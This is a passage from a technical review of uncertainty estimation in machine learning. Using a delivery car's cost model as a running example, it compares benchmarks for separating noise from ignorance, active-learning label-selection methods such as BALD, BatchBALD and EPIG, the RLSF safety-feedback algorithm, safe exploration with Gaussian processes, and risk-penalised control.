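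In their regret task, Paplhám and colleagues sort the test images by a method's ignorance estimate, accept a given share of them starting from the lowest, and compute the average true regret of the accepted images. They repeat this for every share and average the results. They then rescale this average so that 0 corresponds to sorting by the true regret and 1 to a random order.

The table gives the rank correlation between the ranking of methods on this task and their ranking on three others. In selective prediction, the third task, a model gives no answer for the inputs where its uncertainty is highest, and the score depends on its total loss on the rest. Unfamiliar images labeled "near" resemble the training data more than those labeled "far".

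| Dataset | Out-of-distribution detection | Active learning | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 near, 0.04 far | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| DCIC (median) | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 near, 0.47 far | −0.08 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, the regret rankings from two random seeds correlate at 0.93, so chance variation in training does not explain the low figures. The DCIC results are less reliable. The rankings from the two seeds did not agree significantly on three of the eight datasets, and the medians exclude those three.

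DDU measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features. On the DCIC datasets, it was the best method on average at detecting unfamiliar images but ranked fourteenth of fifteen on regret, with a score of 0.949, barely better than random. A designer who chose DDU for a cost model because of its detection results would be able to detect unfamiliar roads well, but would get almost no information about where the predicted probabilities are wrong on ordinary roads.

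This conflict would remain even with perfect estimates. The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the ratio of an input's density outside the training distribution to its density inside it, which doesn't depend on labels. Paplhám and colleagues also built a one-dimensional problem where they knew the function, the noise and the density of the training data, and used the ideal score for each of five objectives to select a fifth of the inputs. For every pair of objectives, at most 35 percent of the inputs selected for either one were selected for both.

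The regret score depends only on how a method orders the images, so a method can score well even if its predictions are poor. On CIFAR-10H the best score, 0.153, went to an evidential network, a single network that outputs a distribution over probabilities. Its uncertainty was the best at ranking its own predictions from good to bad, but those predictions were the worst of the fourteen by regret. The average regret of its accepted images was 0.81 nats, against 0.14 for the deep ensemble, which scored 0.478. A car that can rarely request help would do better with the ensemble.

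The detailed tables show that for thirteen of the fourteen methods, the noise estimate sorted the CIFAR-10H images by true regret better than the ignorance estimate did. The margins are mostly small (0.450 against 0.478 for the deep ensemble), but the ignorance estimate should have been clearly better than the noise estimate if the two measured what their names suggest. Part of the explanation is that regret on this dataset is highest where people disagree, so an estimate that tracks the noise well also tracks regret fairly well.

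### The best rule for abstaining

Suppose the car can hand any decision to a human operator. It should decide as often as possible by itself, while keeping its average loss under one limit and its average regret under another. Let $A^*$ be the true noise at an input and $E^*$ the true regret, so that the expected loss is $A^*+E^*$. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the car should decide alone whenever

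$$(1-\lambda)\,A^* + \lambda\,E^* \le \tau, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \lambda \le 1 ,$$

where the two limits determine $\lambda$ and $\tau$.

The argument is simplest if the limits apply to totals instead of averages. Put a price $u$ on each unit of loss and a price $v$ on each unit of regret, high enough that the car just meets its limits. Deciding alone is worth 1 and costs $u(A^*+E^*) + vE^*$, so the car should do it when

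$$u\,A^* + (u+v)\,E^* < 1 .$$

Dividing by $2u+v$ makes the weights add up to 1 and gives $\lambda = (u+v)/(2u+v)$. $\lambda$ is always at least one half, because regret counts against both limits and noise against only one. If only the loss has a limit, $v=0$ and the rule reduces to total uncertainty. If only the regret has a limit, $u=0$ and the rule no longer depends on noise.

Half of all passes at the crossing are unsafe. If the road at the flooded underpass has collapsed, every pass there is unsafe. The model predicts 0.5 in both places. The expected loss is 0.693 nats in each, so total uncertainty can't separate them. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the score is 0.173 at the crossing and 0.520 at the underpass, so the car hands over the underpass first.

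The theorem holds for any non-negative loss, so a designer could replace forecasting error with actual harm, although ties between inputs may then complicate the rule. Its other assumptions fit a car less well. It weights all handovers equally, even though stopping on a motorway is worse than stopping in a car park. The limits apply to averages, so the theorem doesn't cover a limit on the worst cases. The rule also requires the true $A^*$ and $E^*$.

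In practice a designer would have to use the estimates. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far the results then fall short of the optimum, on a scale where 0 is the optimal trade-off between coverage, loss and regret, and 1 is a random order. They chose the weights for each method's two estimates on the test data, which favoured the methods. On most datasets a single score would have been nearly optimal, because the inputs with the highest total loss also had the highest regret. The two targets differed clearly on two DCIC datasets, Pig and Treeversity#6. On these, the best weighted sum came only 4 and 9 percent closer to the optimum than the best single estimate, for the median method, and the remaining gaps were 0.40 and 0.28.

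The theory gives a good reason to want both numbers, but present methods do not estimate them accurately enough for the second to add much. Two datasets are weak evidence for a general conclusion, but they are the ones in this benchmark where accurately separating noise from ignorance could have helped most.

### Labels chosen by the true regret

Repeated labels make it possible to test whether replacing a weak ignorance estimate with a perfect one would help choose better images to label. Paplhám and colleagues computed the current network's true regret on every unlabelled image, requested labels for the images with the highest regret, retrained the network and repeated the process.

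On the DCIC datasets, selecting by the true regret gave lower accuracy, averaged over the rounds, in 79 of 81 comparisons with ordinary scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction. When each label revealed the whole distribution of human answers, accuracy stayed within 3 percent of random selection. When each label revealed only the majority answer, accuracy fell below random selection in every run on six of the seven datasets that could be tested. On Pig, for example, average accuracy was 0.477 with the true regret and 0.510 with random selection.

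Selection by true regret partly recovered by the last round, which the averages don't show. With majority answers as labels, networks trained on examples selected by true regret finished ahead of those trained on randomly selected examples on five of the seven datasets, by up to 2.6 percentage points. Selecting by regret seems to have hurt most while labels were few. On APPA-REAL, it helped on average from the start. When labels revealed the full distribution, it gave a lower age-estimation error than random selection for all fourteen methods, though for ten of them, selecting by one of the method's own estimates gave a still lower error.

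Regret measures the current model's error at one input, while a label's value depends on how it changes predictions across all inputs. An unusual junction that the car will meet only once may have very high regret, but labelling it would do little to improve predictions on other roads. Labelling a moderately uncertain junction of a common type may help far more. The ideal score for a single label is therefore the expected fall in regret over the whole distribution of inputs, which requires retraining the model for each candidate and each possible answer.

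Success in active learning is weak evidence that a method can identify where its predictions are wrong. Across 31 ways of choosing labels for one network on CIFAR-10, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.76 with low average regret in the retrained networks, but only 0.17 with how well an ignorance estimate ranked that regret.

### When noise and ignorance rise together

Before anyone had measured regret on these datasets, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tried a simpler test of the split in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. If the two estimates measure different things, they should not always rise and fall together. The researchers computed the rank correlation between the noise estimate and the mutual information for each of twelve methods that produce many predictions per image. The correlation was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in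 a thousand classes, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the two estimates capture the same thing in practice.

Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities may be correlated too. If a car has rarely driven on ice, its ignorance about icy roads is high, and outcomes there also vary more by chance, so accurate estimates of both ignorance and noise would be high. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the true noise and the true regret was 0.87. This figure should be compared with 0.93, since both come from CIFAR-10 images, and the difference is small.

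Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They correlated human disagreement with their models' estimates of ignorance, and from this estimated that at most 0.45 of the correlation on ImageNet was inevitable. But the quality of those ignorance estimates is in question, and errors in them would tend to lower the calculated correlation. The 0.87 is better evidence because it uses the measured regret, though it covers only one dataset and one way of training.

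The CIFAR-10H networks learned from one label per image. On every DCIC dataset, the true noise and the true regret were less correlated when the networks learned from the full distribution of human answers instead. The correlation fell from 0.12 to −0.16 on Pig and from 0.65 to 0.37 on MiceBone. A network trained on a single answer for an ambiguous image probably becomes too confident about it, which raises its regret where the noise is high. Cost models usually learn from single labels, so their noise and regret may well be correlated in the same way.

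The correlation between a method's two estimates isn't enough to judge the method. On CIFAR-10H, the evidential network's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.999, nearly the worst possible result by the standard of Mucsányi and colleagues, yet the network sorted the images by true regret better than any other method.

Their other tests compare each estimate with something outside the model, and the results are harder to dismiss. Almost every method's uncertainty had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the entropy of human labels on ImageNet, even after they picked the best of up to fourteen ways to turn its predictions into a score. One score, based on distance from the training data in the network's features, had no correlation with human disagreement but was the best at detecting corrupted images, a task for which it had been tuned. Its correlation with the plain entropy of an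 ordinary network was just 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest building the two estimates separately, as in this pair. This has some appeal for a cost model, provided that the designer keeps in mind that DDU scored poorly on regret and uses the distance only to warn of unfamiliar roads.

### Errors that every model shares

With a known formula, researchers can draw as many fresh datasets as they like and observe how much a trained model really varies. *Position* does this for the curve

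$$y = \sin\!\Big(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\Big) + \varepsilon ,$$

where $x$ runs from 0 to 1 and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of $x^2$. On the left the curve oscillates fast and there is almost no noise (0.01 at $x=0.1$). On the right it is smooth and the noise is large (0.81 at $x=0.9$). A good split should therefore report ignorance on the left and noise on the right.

A deep ensemble reported noise on the left as well. The networks smoothed over the fast oscillations, and because they all did so in much the same way, they hardly disagreed. Each of them also learned a variance from the gaps between its predictions and the data, and these gaps included its own error. On average, the learned variance is

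$$\hat\sigma^2 \approx \sigma^2 + (\text{error of the mean})^2 .$$

Suppose the damage on a cobbled street averages €5 with a variance of 1, and all five of the car's models predict €2. Outcomes miss this prediction by about €3, so each model learns a variance of $1 + 3^2 = 10$. The split then gives a noise of 10 and an ignorance of 0. The true noise is 1, and the other 9 is regret that a better model would remove. A designer who followed the split would stop collecting data on cobbled streets.

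The experiment also measured the variation that an ensemble could in principle capture. The reference was 200 networks, trained from ten random initialisations on each of twenty fresh datasets. A ten-member deep ensemble trained on one dataset captured only the variation between initialisations and so underestimated the total. Jain and Bates recover the rest by training each member on a resampled copy of the data, but here the estimate was still too low. Even the variation among the 200 networks excludes the error they share, because it is measured around their own average instead of the true curve.

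*Position* recommends treating ignorance estimates as lower bounds and checking for shared errors separately on held-out data. This check would work on the cobbled street, since new trips would cost €3 more than predicted on average. The advice is a sound rule of thumb for ordinary ensembles, but it has exceptions. In Young's linear models, an ensemble with large starting weights gives a higher ignorance estimate than the correct posterior does, so a designer can't assume every estimate is too low.

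### Questions with several right answers

Language models offer a test with more realistic inputs. Most tests of their uncertainty use questions with one right answer, such as which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) proves that almost any measure of uncertainty will look good on such questions. For these questions, the true noise is zero and the regret is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the right answer. If there are two candidate answers and the entropy of the prediction is at least 0.5 nats, neither answer can have a probability above about 0.8, so the regret is at least 0.22 nats whichever is right. Mutual information of at least 0.5 nats gives the same guarantee, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy.

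The guarantee no longer holds once several answers may be right. Suppose half of the car's models give the underpass a violation probability of 0.02 and half give it 0.98, but the true probability is 0.5, perhaps because the water level varies from hour to hour. Mutual information is then 0.595 nats, although the regret of the average prediction is zero. If instead all the models predict 0.5 and the true probability is 1, mutual information is zero and the regret is 0.693 nats. In both cases, as with the black ice on the bridge, none of the models predicted the true probability.

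To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. Yang, Yoo and Lee had already compiled questions with several answers in *MAQA*, arguing that single-answer tests remove the noise that real queries contain. Tomov and colleagues added probabilities by counting how often each answer appears with the question's subject in a body of text. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives a noise of about 1.1 nats. On two such sets of questions, measures based on varied answers, on ensembles and on the models' internal states all fell to near-random performance at identifying regret.

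Whether that is a failure depends on the use. A model that answers "heat" 98 percent of the time and gives the other two answers 1 percent each has a regret of about 1.9 nats, but all its answers are correct, so someone who only wants a right answer has no reason to worry. A cost model's output, however, is the probability itself. If it predicts 0.98 where the truth is 0.35, the car will avoid a road that it might have used, and underestimating the danger could be fatal. The result therefore matters more for cost models than for the quizzes that produced it. A split that looks reliable on hazards that are either always or never dangerous may fail at the crossing, which is only sometimes dangerous.

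### Actions and rare harms

Tests on photographs and quiz questions leave out much of what makes costs hard to predict. People can label the same photograph fifty times, but the car takes only one action in each state, so nobody observes what would have happened if it had braked instead. Many harms are also too rare to show up reliably in fifty labels. If a manoeuvre causes a violation once in a thousand attempts, there is a 95 percent chance that fifty attempts will all be safe, and the manoeuvre will then look free of both danger and noise.

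Regret in nats also gives such harms little weight. A model that predicts 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000 understates the danger tenfold, but its regret is only 0.0014 nats. A model that predicts 0.45 when the truth is 0.5 has a regret of 0.0050 nats, more than three times as much. A cost model needs a regret test in units of harm, because a benchmark based on logarithmic loss ranks the second error as worse even if the rare violation kills someone and the common one scratches a bumper.

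A simulator could supply the missing repetitions. It can restart from the same state, run the same action 10,000 times with new random disturbances, and then repeat the process with the brakes on. If the true violation rate is 1 in 1,000, 10,000 runs yield about ten violations, give or take three, which is enough to detect a tenfold error. The resulting probabilities are true of the simulator, but they hold for real driving only as far as it models pedestrians and ice accurately.

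Even then, a test on a fixed sample of states would underestimate how much the cost model's errors matter. Paplhám and colleagues average regret over images chosen without regard to the model's errors, whereas training pushes a policy towards high-reward manoeuvres whose danger the model understates. If the model is badly wrong about 1 percent of manoeuvres, its average regret may be very low, yet the trained car may still spend most of its time performing those manoeuvres.

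## Experiments on choosing which costs to label

Evaluators can watch only a small share of what a car records. Active learning uses the cost model's own uncertainty to decide which recordings they should watch. The labelling loop has four steps:

1. Train an ensemble of cost models on the labels collected so far.
2. Score every unlabelled recording by how much its label would probably help.
3. Ask the evaluator about the recordings with the highest scores.
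4. Add the answers to the training data and start again.

In reinforcement learning, the policy also trains against the new cost model between rounds and produces new recordings as it drives. Researchers can use the same loop to choose pairs of answers for people to compare when training a cost model for a language model.

### Labels wasted on noise

A loop that scores by predictive entropy keeps requesting labels for noisy places such as the crossing. The delivery car's pool might hold a thousand recordings of the crossing and twenty of the icy bridge. This loop would then reach the bridge only after labeling every crossing recording, whereas a loop that scores by mutual information would start with the bridge. Mutual information can work well here, despite being a poor estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty, because the loop only has to pick the next few labels.

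Depeweg and colleagues measured the benefit on three simulated problems. In each, they trained their network, which has latent noise inputs, on an uneven set of examples and used it to choose new ones from a pool spread uniformly over the inputs. They continued for 150 rounds and ran every experiment five times.

In the first problem, outcomes follow a wave with noise that varies along it. The 750 starting examples cluster in three places with gaps between them, and the noise is strongest in the middle cluster, where data are plentiful. In the second, each outcome is equally likely to lie near either of two curves, and examples become scarcer towards the right. The third, called wet-chicken, simulates a canoe on a river with a waterfall. If the canoe goes over, it starts again at the other end of the river.

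The table gives the average log-likelihood of held-out outcomes, where higher is better.

| Problem | Labels chosen by mutual information | Labels chosen by predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Varying noise | −1.79 ± 0.03 | −1.92 ± 0.03 |
| Two curves | −2.04 ± 0.01 | −2.06 ± 0.02 |
| Wet-chicken | 1.18 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.20 |

A gain of 0.13 means the model assigned the true outcomes about 14 percent more probability density, in geometric mean. The gain of 0.61 on wet-chicken means about 84 percent more.

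There is almost no gain on the second problem because both scores pick mostly the same inputs. The two curves are about equally far apart at either end of the range, so noise is about the same at both ends. Ignorance rises to the right, where data are scarce, and total uncertainty rises with it. Separating noise from ignorance therefore helps only if they are high in different places, and on CIFAR-10H they mostly were not.

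In the wet-chicken benchmark, data were scarcest in one corner of the river, but ignorance was highest in another, at the waterfall, where the canoe's motion is harder to learn. Choosing which costs to label by visit counts alone would therefore have favored the wrong corner.

The comparison omits randomly chosen labels. Its other baseline, a Gaussian process, did worse on all three problems, but it can represent only bell-curve noise, so its scores are weak evidence about how to choose labels.

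### Ten recordings of the same underpass

Most loops request labels in batches so that the evaluator doesn't have to wait for the model to retrain after every label. The obvious method, taking the ten recordings with the highest BALD scores, can fill a batch with recordings of the same situation, such as ten of the flooded underpass.

At the underpass, two of the car's four models give a violation probability of 0.02 and two give 0.98. One label there provides 0.595 nats of information. A second label from the same place has the same BALD score but adds only 0.067 nats, because the first nearly settles which pair of models is right. At a roundabout, the first and third models give 0.1 and the second and fourth give 0.9. The BALD score is lower there, at 0.368 nats, but the models split into different pairs, so a label adds the full 0.368 nats regardless of the underpass label. A good batch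 would therefore include one recording from each place.

BatchBALD, the method of Kirsch and colleagues, scores the batch as a whole by the mutual information between all its labels together and the model parameters:

$$I(y_1,\dots,y_b;\theta) = H(y_1,\dots,y_b) - \sum_{i=1}^b \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y_i\mid\theta)\big] .$$

The last term is easy to compute because the labels are independent once we know the right model. The joint entropy is harder because ten yes/no labels have 1,024 possible combinations. There are also too many possible batches to score them all, so the algorithm builds one greedily, each time adding the recording that raises the joint score most. With exact scores, this gets at least 63 percent of the information in the best possible batch. The algorithm also has to use the same sampled models for every recording, or it can't detect that two labels would give the same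 information.

To test this, Kirsch and colleagues tripled a set of handwritten digits, adding slight noise to the copies. With batches of ten, BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still performed well. On the original digits, BatchBALD reached 95 percent accuracy after 200 labels and BALD after 250 (medians of six runs). On a harder set with 47 classes of letters and digits, BALD couldn't beat random selection even with batches of five, and BatchBALD beat both. On a large set of colour photographs, BatchBALD reached 59 percent accuracy after 1,170 labels and BALD after 1,330. Recordings from a car contain far more near-copies than most image collections, so this correction is probably more important for a cost model than it was on the benchmarks.

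Some labels also take more resources to obtain than others, for instance because some recordings take longer to watch. *ConBatch-BAL* (Morato, Andriotis and Khademi, 2025) adds a budget to the greedy algorithm. One version takes the highest-scoring example that fits within the remaining budget. The other divides the remaining budget by the number of labels still to choose and skips any example that would use more than that share. With an hour for ten recordings, it would start by skipping any longer than six minutes. In tests on aerial photographs of buildings in Rotterdam, where the budget was measured in the distance an inspector would have to travel, both versions needed fewer rounds of labelling than random selection.

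### Information about the roads ahead

BALD also rewards information that never affects a useful prediction. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example with a Gaussian process. As the number of labelled points and their distance from the region of interest increase, the information they provide about the model grows without limit, while the information they provide about predictions in that region falls to zero.

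Their alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures how much a label would reveal about the label of another input $x_*$, drawn at random from the inputs that the model will have to handle:

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[\,I(y;\,y_*\mid x, x_*)\,\big] .$$

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* credits the idea to MacKay's 1992 work. An earlier paper, *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), does too, and notes that MacKay called it the mean marginal information gain.

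In the version of the underpass where half the models give 0.1 and half give 0.9, the BALD score is 0.368 nats. A label there would reduce the entropy of a later pass by 0.222 nats, but if only 1 percent of the car's future driving goes through the underpass, and the label gives no information about other roads, EPIG is 0.0022. At a common type of junction, half the models give 0.1 and half give 0.5. The BALD score is lower, at 0.102 nats, and a label would reduce the entropy of the next such junction by 0.018. But if these junctions make up 40 percent of future driving, EPIG is 0.0070, about three times the figure for the underpass. Labelling by true regret had the same fault as BALD, because it also ignored how common a state was.

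In one simulation with 100,000 unlabelled inputs, BALD did far worse than random selection because it kept choosing inputs at the extremes. Adding more inputs to the pool made BALD even worse. EPIG did not have this problem. Bickford Smith and colleagues then ran three tests on handwritten digits, each with 300 labels and 20 repeats. EPIG beat both BALD and random selection in all three, and its lead was largest when the task was to tell ones from sevens and the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG did almost as well when it drew its target inputs from the pool instead of the true task.

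EPIG normally averages over an ensemble, but *When, Where, How* (2026) computes a version of it with a single network that takes the labelled examples as part of its input. The algorithm determines what a label would change by adding each possible answer to the input and comparing the predictions, without retraining the network.

Frequency alone is a poor basis for choosing a cost model's target inputs if a violation at the underpass could kill someone and one at the junction would scratch a bumper. If the harm is ten times as great at the underpass, weighting by harm ranks the underpass first again. The car's policy can also distort the targets. If the car avoids the underpass because its models disagree, it will rarely drive there, so a score based on its current driving will never select the label that might let it use the road. A designer could avoid this by drawing the targets from the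 routes the car would take if every road were safe.

### Costs with several likely values

These methods suit yes/no labels. When a cost is an amount, such as euros of damage, many active learning loops select the input where the models' means vary most for labelling. That rule misses cases like the €5 manoeuvre, for which two models predict the same average damage but different possible amounts.

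*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* handles such cases with an ensemble of networks that each output a mixture of bell curves. The entropy of such a mixture has simple upper and lower bounds. The score is the lower bound on total entropy minus the upper bound on noise, so it cannot exceed the true mutual information. If the bell curves are narrow, the €5 manoeuvre scores 0.54 nats, while its true mutual information is 0.69 nats and its variance score is zero. The bound is looser when the curves within one network overlap, because the noise term then counts the same spread twice.

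The most demanding test simulated five linked particles. Each particle can rest in either of two valleys, and random kicks sometimes push it from one to the other. The networks had to predict the particles' later positions from 1,100 labelled examples, and the table gives their average loss over five runs.

| How the labels were chosen | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Mutual information bound | 71 |
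| Variance of the models' means | 122 |
| BAIT, a gradient-based method | 281 |
| Core-Set, which spreads labels evenly | 304 |
| Random selection | 518 |

On the other two problems, the bound only tied with Core-Set. There the inputs showed where outcomes would split into several groups, so covering the inputs evenly was enough. All three problems were synthetic, and none involved safety.

### Safe and unsafe labels in constrained reinforcement learning

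The experiments so far show that the choice of what to label matters, but most of them trained ordinary classifiers. RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), a 2024 algorithm by Chirra and colleagues, applies the loop to a cost model and trains a policy on the resulting model.

RLSF must first learn from a label that covers a whole segment. If $p_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is safe, the segment is safe with probability $\prod_t p_t$. Over a thousand steps, this product is only about 0.00004 even if $p_t = 0.99$ throughout, and such small values make training unstable. RLSF therefore trains on single steps, each with its segment's label. It then assigns a cost of 1 to any state and action whose predicted probability of being safe is below one half, and 0 to the rest.

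Given enough correct feedback on every state, the cost learned this way can only overestimate the true cost. An unsafe step always makes its segment unsafe, so its learned cost is 1, and only harmless steps can get the wrong cost. A policy that meets the limit under the learned cost therefore also meets it under the true cost. In one task where the overestimate was large, raising the limit slightly improved the results, though a designer can't know in advance how far it is safe to raise it.

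RLSF chooses which trips to show the evaluator by novelty instead of mutual information, because training an ensemble takes more computation. It converts each state into a short binary code, so that similar states usually share a code, and counts how often each code has appeared in earlier feedback. The evaluator sees a trip if it contains enough states with new codes. The number of requests falls automatically as the policy visits fewer new states.

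Chirra and colleagues compared this rule with random selection and with selection by predictive entropy. Entropy beat random selection, and novelty beat both, using about 1,950 requests while the others had a budget of 2,000. The comparison used only three random seeds and didn't include mutual information or any other measure of disagreement, so it doesn't show whether an ensemble would have been worth the extra computation.

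The experimental conditions also favoured choosing what to label by novelty. In these tasks every state and action is either safe or unsafe, and a script that knew the true cost labelled them without error, so one label for each is enough if every step is labelled separately. At the crossing, where half of all passes are unsafe, one label gives very little information, but a novelty rule would still treat the crossing as familiar afterwards.

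In seven of eleven simulated robot tasks, RLSF earned roughly 80 percent or more of the reward of the best policy trained with the true cost. In a task where a simple robot has to circle without leaving a safe zone, it broke the limit on 1.9 percent of steps, compared with 11 and 35 percent for two rival methods that received feedback on every trip. In the task with the least margin, its average cost was 41.25 against a limit of 40. The cost learned from the simple robot also worked for training a four-legged one. With that cost, the four-legged robot broke the circling limit on 0.18 percent of steps, compared with 0.63 percent with the true cost, but it earned about a quarter less reward.

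The cut-off at one half would be a serious flaw for driving. If one in ten passes over a road ends in a violation, RLSF learns a cost of zero for that road, even though the risk is ten times what a limit of 0.01 allows.

### Rare violations and mistaken evaluators

Labels are hard to choose because most driving is safe. If one recording in a thousand contains a violation, 300 randomly chosen recordings have a 74 percent chance of containing none. Choosing recordings with a good score should help, but Kirsch and colleagues warn that BALD and BatchBALD do poorly when the classes in the test data are unbalanced, as they nearly always are for a cost model. The closest test is the unbalanced digit experiment by Bickford Smith and colleagues, where each rare digit made up 1.8 percent of the pool, 18 times the share of violations in the example above. Any score based on disagreement will also be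 low for a dangerous road that every model considers safe, so that road won't be chosen for labeling.

A good score should also account for evaluators' mistakes. Suppose a road is either always or never unsafe, with even odds. A label from an evaluator who is wrong one time in ten provides 0.368 nats of information. A label from one who is wrong three times in ten provides 0.082, less than a quarter as much. If the algorithm assumes that both are infallible, it counts each label as 0.693 nats, and a single wrong label makes it permanently certain of the wrong answer.

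*Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) presents an algorithm that tries to work out which variables in a system cause which others by asking an expert about one pair at a time. Its model treats the chance of a wrong answer as noise, which the BALD score subtracts. In simulations, the BALD score did as well as or better than the alternatives even when the experts were less reliable than the algorithm assumed, biased towards one direction of cause, or much noisier. On data about 50 human genes, choosing pairs by BALD score kept improving the results and was clearly ahead after 100 questions, while asking about the most uncertain pairs gave worse results as the number of questions grew.

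All the experts in these tests were simulated. The proof that the method eventually finds the truth assumes that the expert's most probable answer is always the correct one, which is false when every evaluator overlooks a cyclist.

### Queries too dangerous to try

An evaluator can label a recording without risk, but some labels can be obtained only if the car performs the action. For example, the car could find out whether it can take a wet bend at 50 km/h by driving it at that speed, but a safety limit should prevent this.

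Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, let the algorithm test only actions that it already believes to be safe, and choose among them by what they reveal about the others. A Gaussian process predicts a safety margin $f(x)$ for every action, where a negative margin means a violation. The algorithm starts from one action known to be safe. Its safe set contains that action and every other whose predicted margin stays above zero after subtracting a multiple $\beta$ of its standard deviation. The next test is

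$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{x \in \text{safe set}} \; \max_{z} \; I\big(y_x;\, \mathbb{1}[f(z)\ge 0]\big) ,$$

where $y_x$ is the margin measured at $x$ and $z$ can be any action, safe or not.

The information here is only about whether $z$ is safe. If an action has a margin of 10 metres, give or take 2, measuring it could reveal much about the exact margin, but its safety isn't in doubt, so its score is close to zero. BALD also counts information that doesn't affect the decision, so it would label a road that the car must avoid whichever model is right.

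Suppose the predicted margin at 50 km/h has a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 1 metre, which gives a 16 percent chance of a violation and an entropy of 0.438 nats. The car can safely test the bend at 45 or 35 km/h, where the margin also has a standard deviation of 1 metre. Its correlation with the margin at 50 is 0.9 at 45 km/h and 0.5 at 35. With exact measurements, testing at 45 would provide 0.247 nats of information about whether 50 km/h causes a violation, and testing at 35 would provide 0.058. But if the tyres start to slide at 45 and add measurement noise of 2 metres, that test provides only 0.037 nats, and the car should test at 35. Older methods that use only the standard deviation of the predicted margin can't take this into account.

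On 100 random test functions, the method enlarged the safe set at least as fast as every tested version of StageOpt, which also needs to know how steeply the margin can change. It found the full range of safe settings for controllers that balance a pendulum and a pole on a cart. In a problem with nine or ten dimensions, where one half of the space was noisier than the other, the method moved on to better regions while its rivals stayed near the start.

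The safety guarantee holds with high probability over all tests together if the Gaussian process suits the true function and $\beta$ is large enough. In practice, Bottero and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2, which allows about a 2.3 percent chance of a violation for a test at the very edge of the safe set. A hundred such tests would produce about two violations, which is acceptable for a simulated pendulum but not for a car driving near pedestrians.

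*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version that also searches for the best action within the safe set. The paper proves that the algorithm eventually identifies the largest region it can reach through safe steps alone. The algorithm still cannot reach safe actions on the far side of a dangerous gap.

The flooded underpass is such a case. Driving on dry roads gives no information about the underpass, so every safe test scores zero and the algorithm will never clear it for use. The label has to come from a source other than the car's own driving, such as a person with a measuring pole.

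## Simulated control with separate weights for noise and ignorance

The car can't safely test the underpass, but it can simulate the trip with a learned dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The spread of costs over many simulated trips reflects both noise and ignorance, which a controller can weight separately. Researchers agree that noise should be penalized or given no weight. They disagree about ignorance, which some controllers penalize and others reward. The right choice depends mainly on whether the car will keep learning.

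### A penalty with two weights

Depeweg and colleagues designed their controller for a fixed batch of recordings from a system that is already running, such as a turbine. Operators restrict experiments on such machines to avoid damage, so the controller has to make do with the data it has. A Bayesian network with latent noise inputs learns the dynamics from the recordings, and a candidate policy then runs in simulation for $T$ steps. If $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $W$ are the network's weights, the law of total variance gives

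$$\mathrm{Var}(c_t) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_W\big(\mathbb{E}[c_t\mid W]\big)}_{I_t\ \text{(ignorance)}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_W\big[\mathrm{Var}(c_t\mid W)\big]}_{N_t\ \text{(noise)}} .$$

The policy that the algorithm looks for minimizes

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[c_t] + \sqrt{\beta^2 I_t + \eta^2 N_t}\Big),$$

where the designer chooses the weight $\beta$ for ignorance and $\eta$ for noise. The square root puts the penalty in the same units as the cost. Equal weights give the traditional penalty on the standard deviation, and two zeros give the plain expected cost. The nested simulations described earlier supply estimates of $I_t$ and $N_t$, and gradient descent adjusts the policy.

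Because both terms are under one square root, a noise penalty weakens the ignorance penalty. With $\beta = 1$ and no weight on noise, ignorance with a standard deviation of €3 adds €3 to the score. If noise with a standard deviation of €4 gets the same weight, the penalty is €5, compared with €4 for noise alone, so ignorance adds only €1.

Depeweg and colleagues apply the penalty to every step instead of the trip's total because a low spread at every step implies a low spread in the total, but the reverse is not true. If one model predicts costs of 1 and then 3, and another predicts 3 and then 1, they agree on the total but disagree at both steps. Over long trips, however, a per-step penalty can overstate how much noise adds to the spread of the total. If the cost has a standard deviation of 1 at each of 100 steps, the total has a standard deviation of 10 when the cause is independent noise,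 but 100 when the cause is one persistent error in the model. With both weights at 1, the penalty adds up to 100 in both cases. A designer with a limit on the whole trip should therefore give noise a lower weight than ignorance.

### Why the ignorance term measures model bias

A policy trained in a learned model may do much worse in the real system. Depeweg and colleagues define this model bias as the squared difference between true and predicted average costs, summed over the steps:

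$$b = \sum_{t}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[c_t] - \mathbb{E}[c_t]\big)^2 .$$

Nobody can compute $b$ without the true dynamics. But suppose that the true system is a network of the same kind, with weights $W^*$ that are a random draw from the posterior. The true average cost is then $\mathbb{E}[c_t\mid W^*]$, and the predicted cost $\mathbb{E}[c_t]$ is the mean of that quantity over the posterior. The expected squared distance of a quantity from its own mean is its variance, so

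$$\mathbb{E}[b] = \sum_t \mathrm{Var}_{W}\big(\mathbb{E}[c_t\mid W]\big) = \sum_t I_t .$$

The earlier reading of ignorance as expected regret under squared loss uses the same argument.

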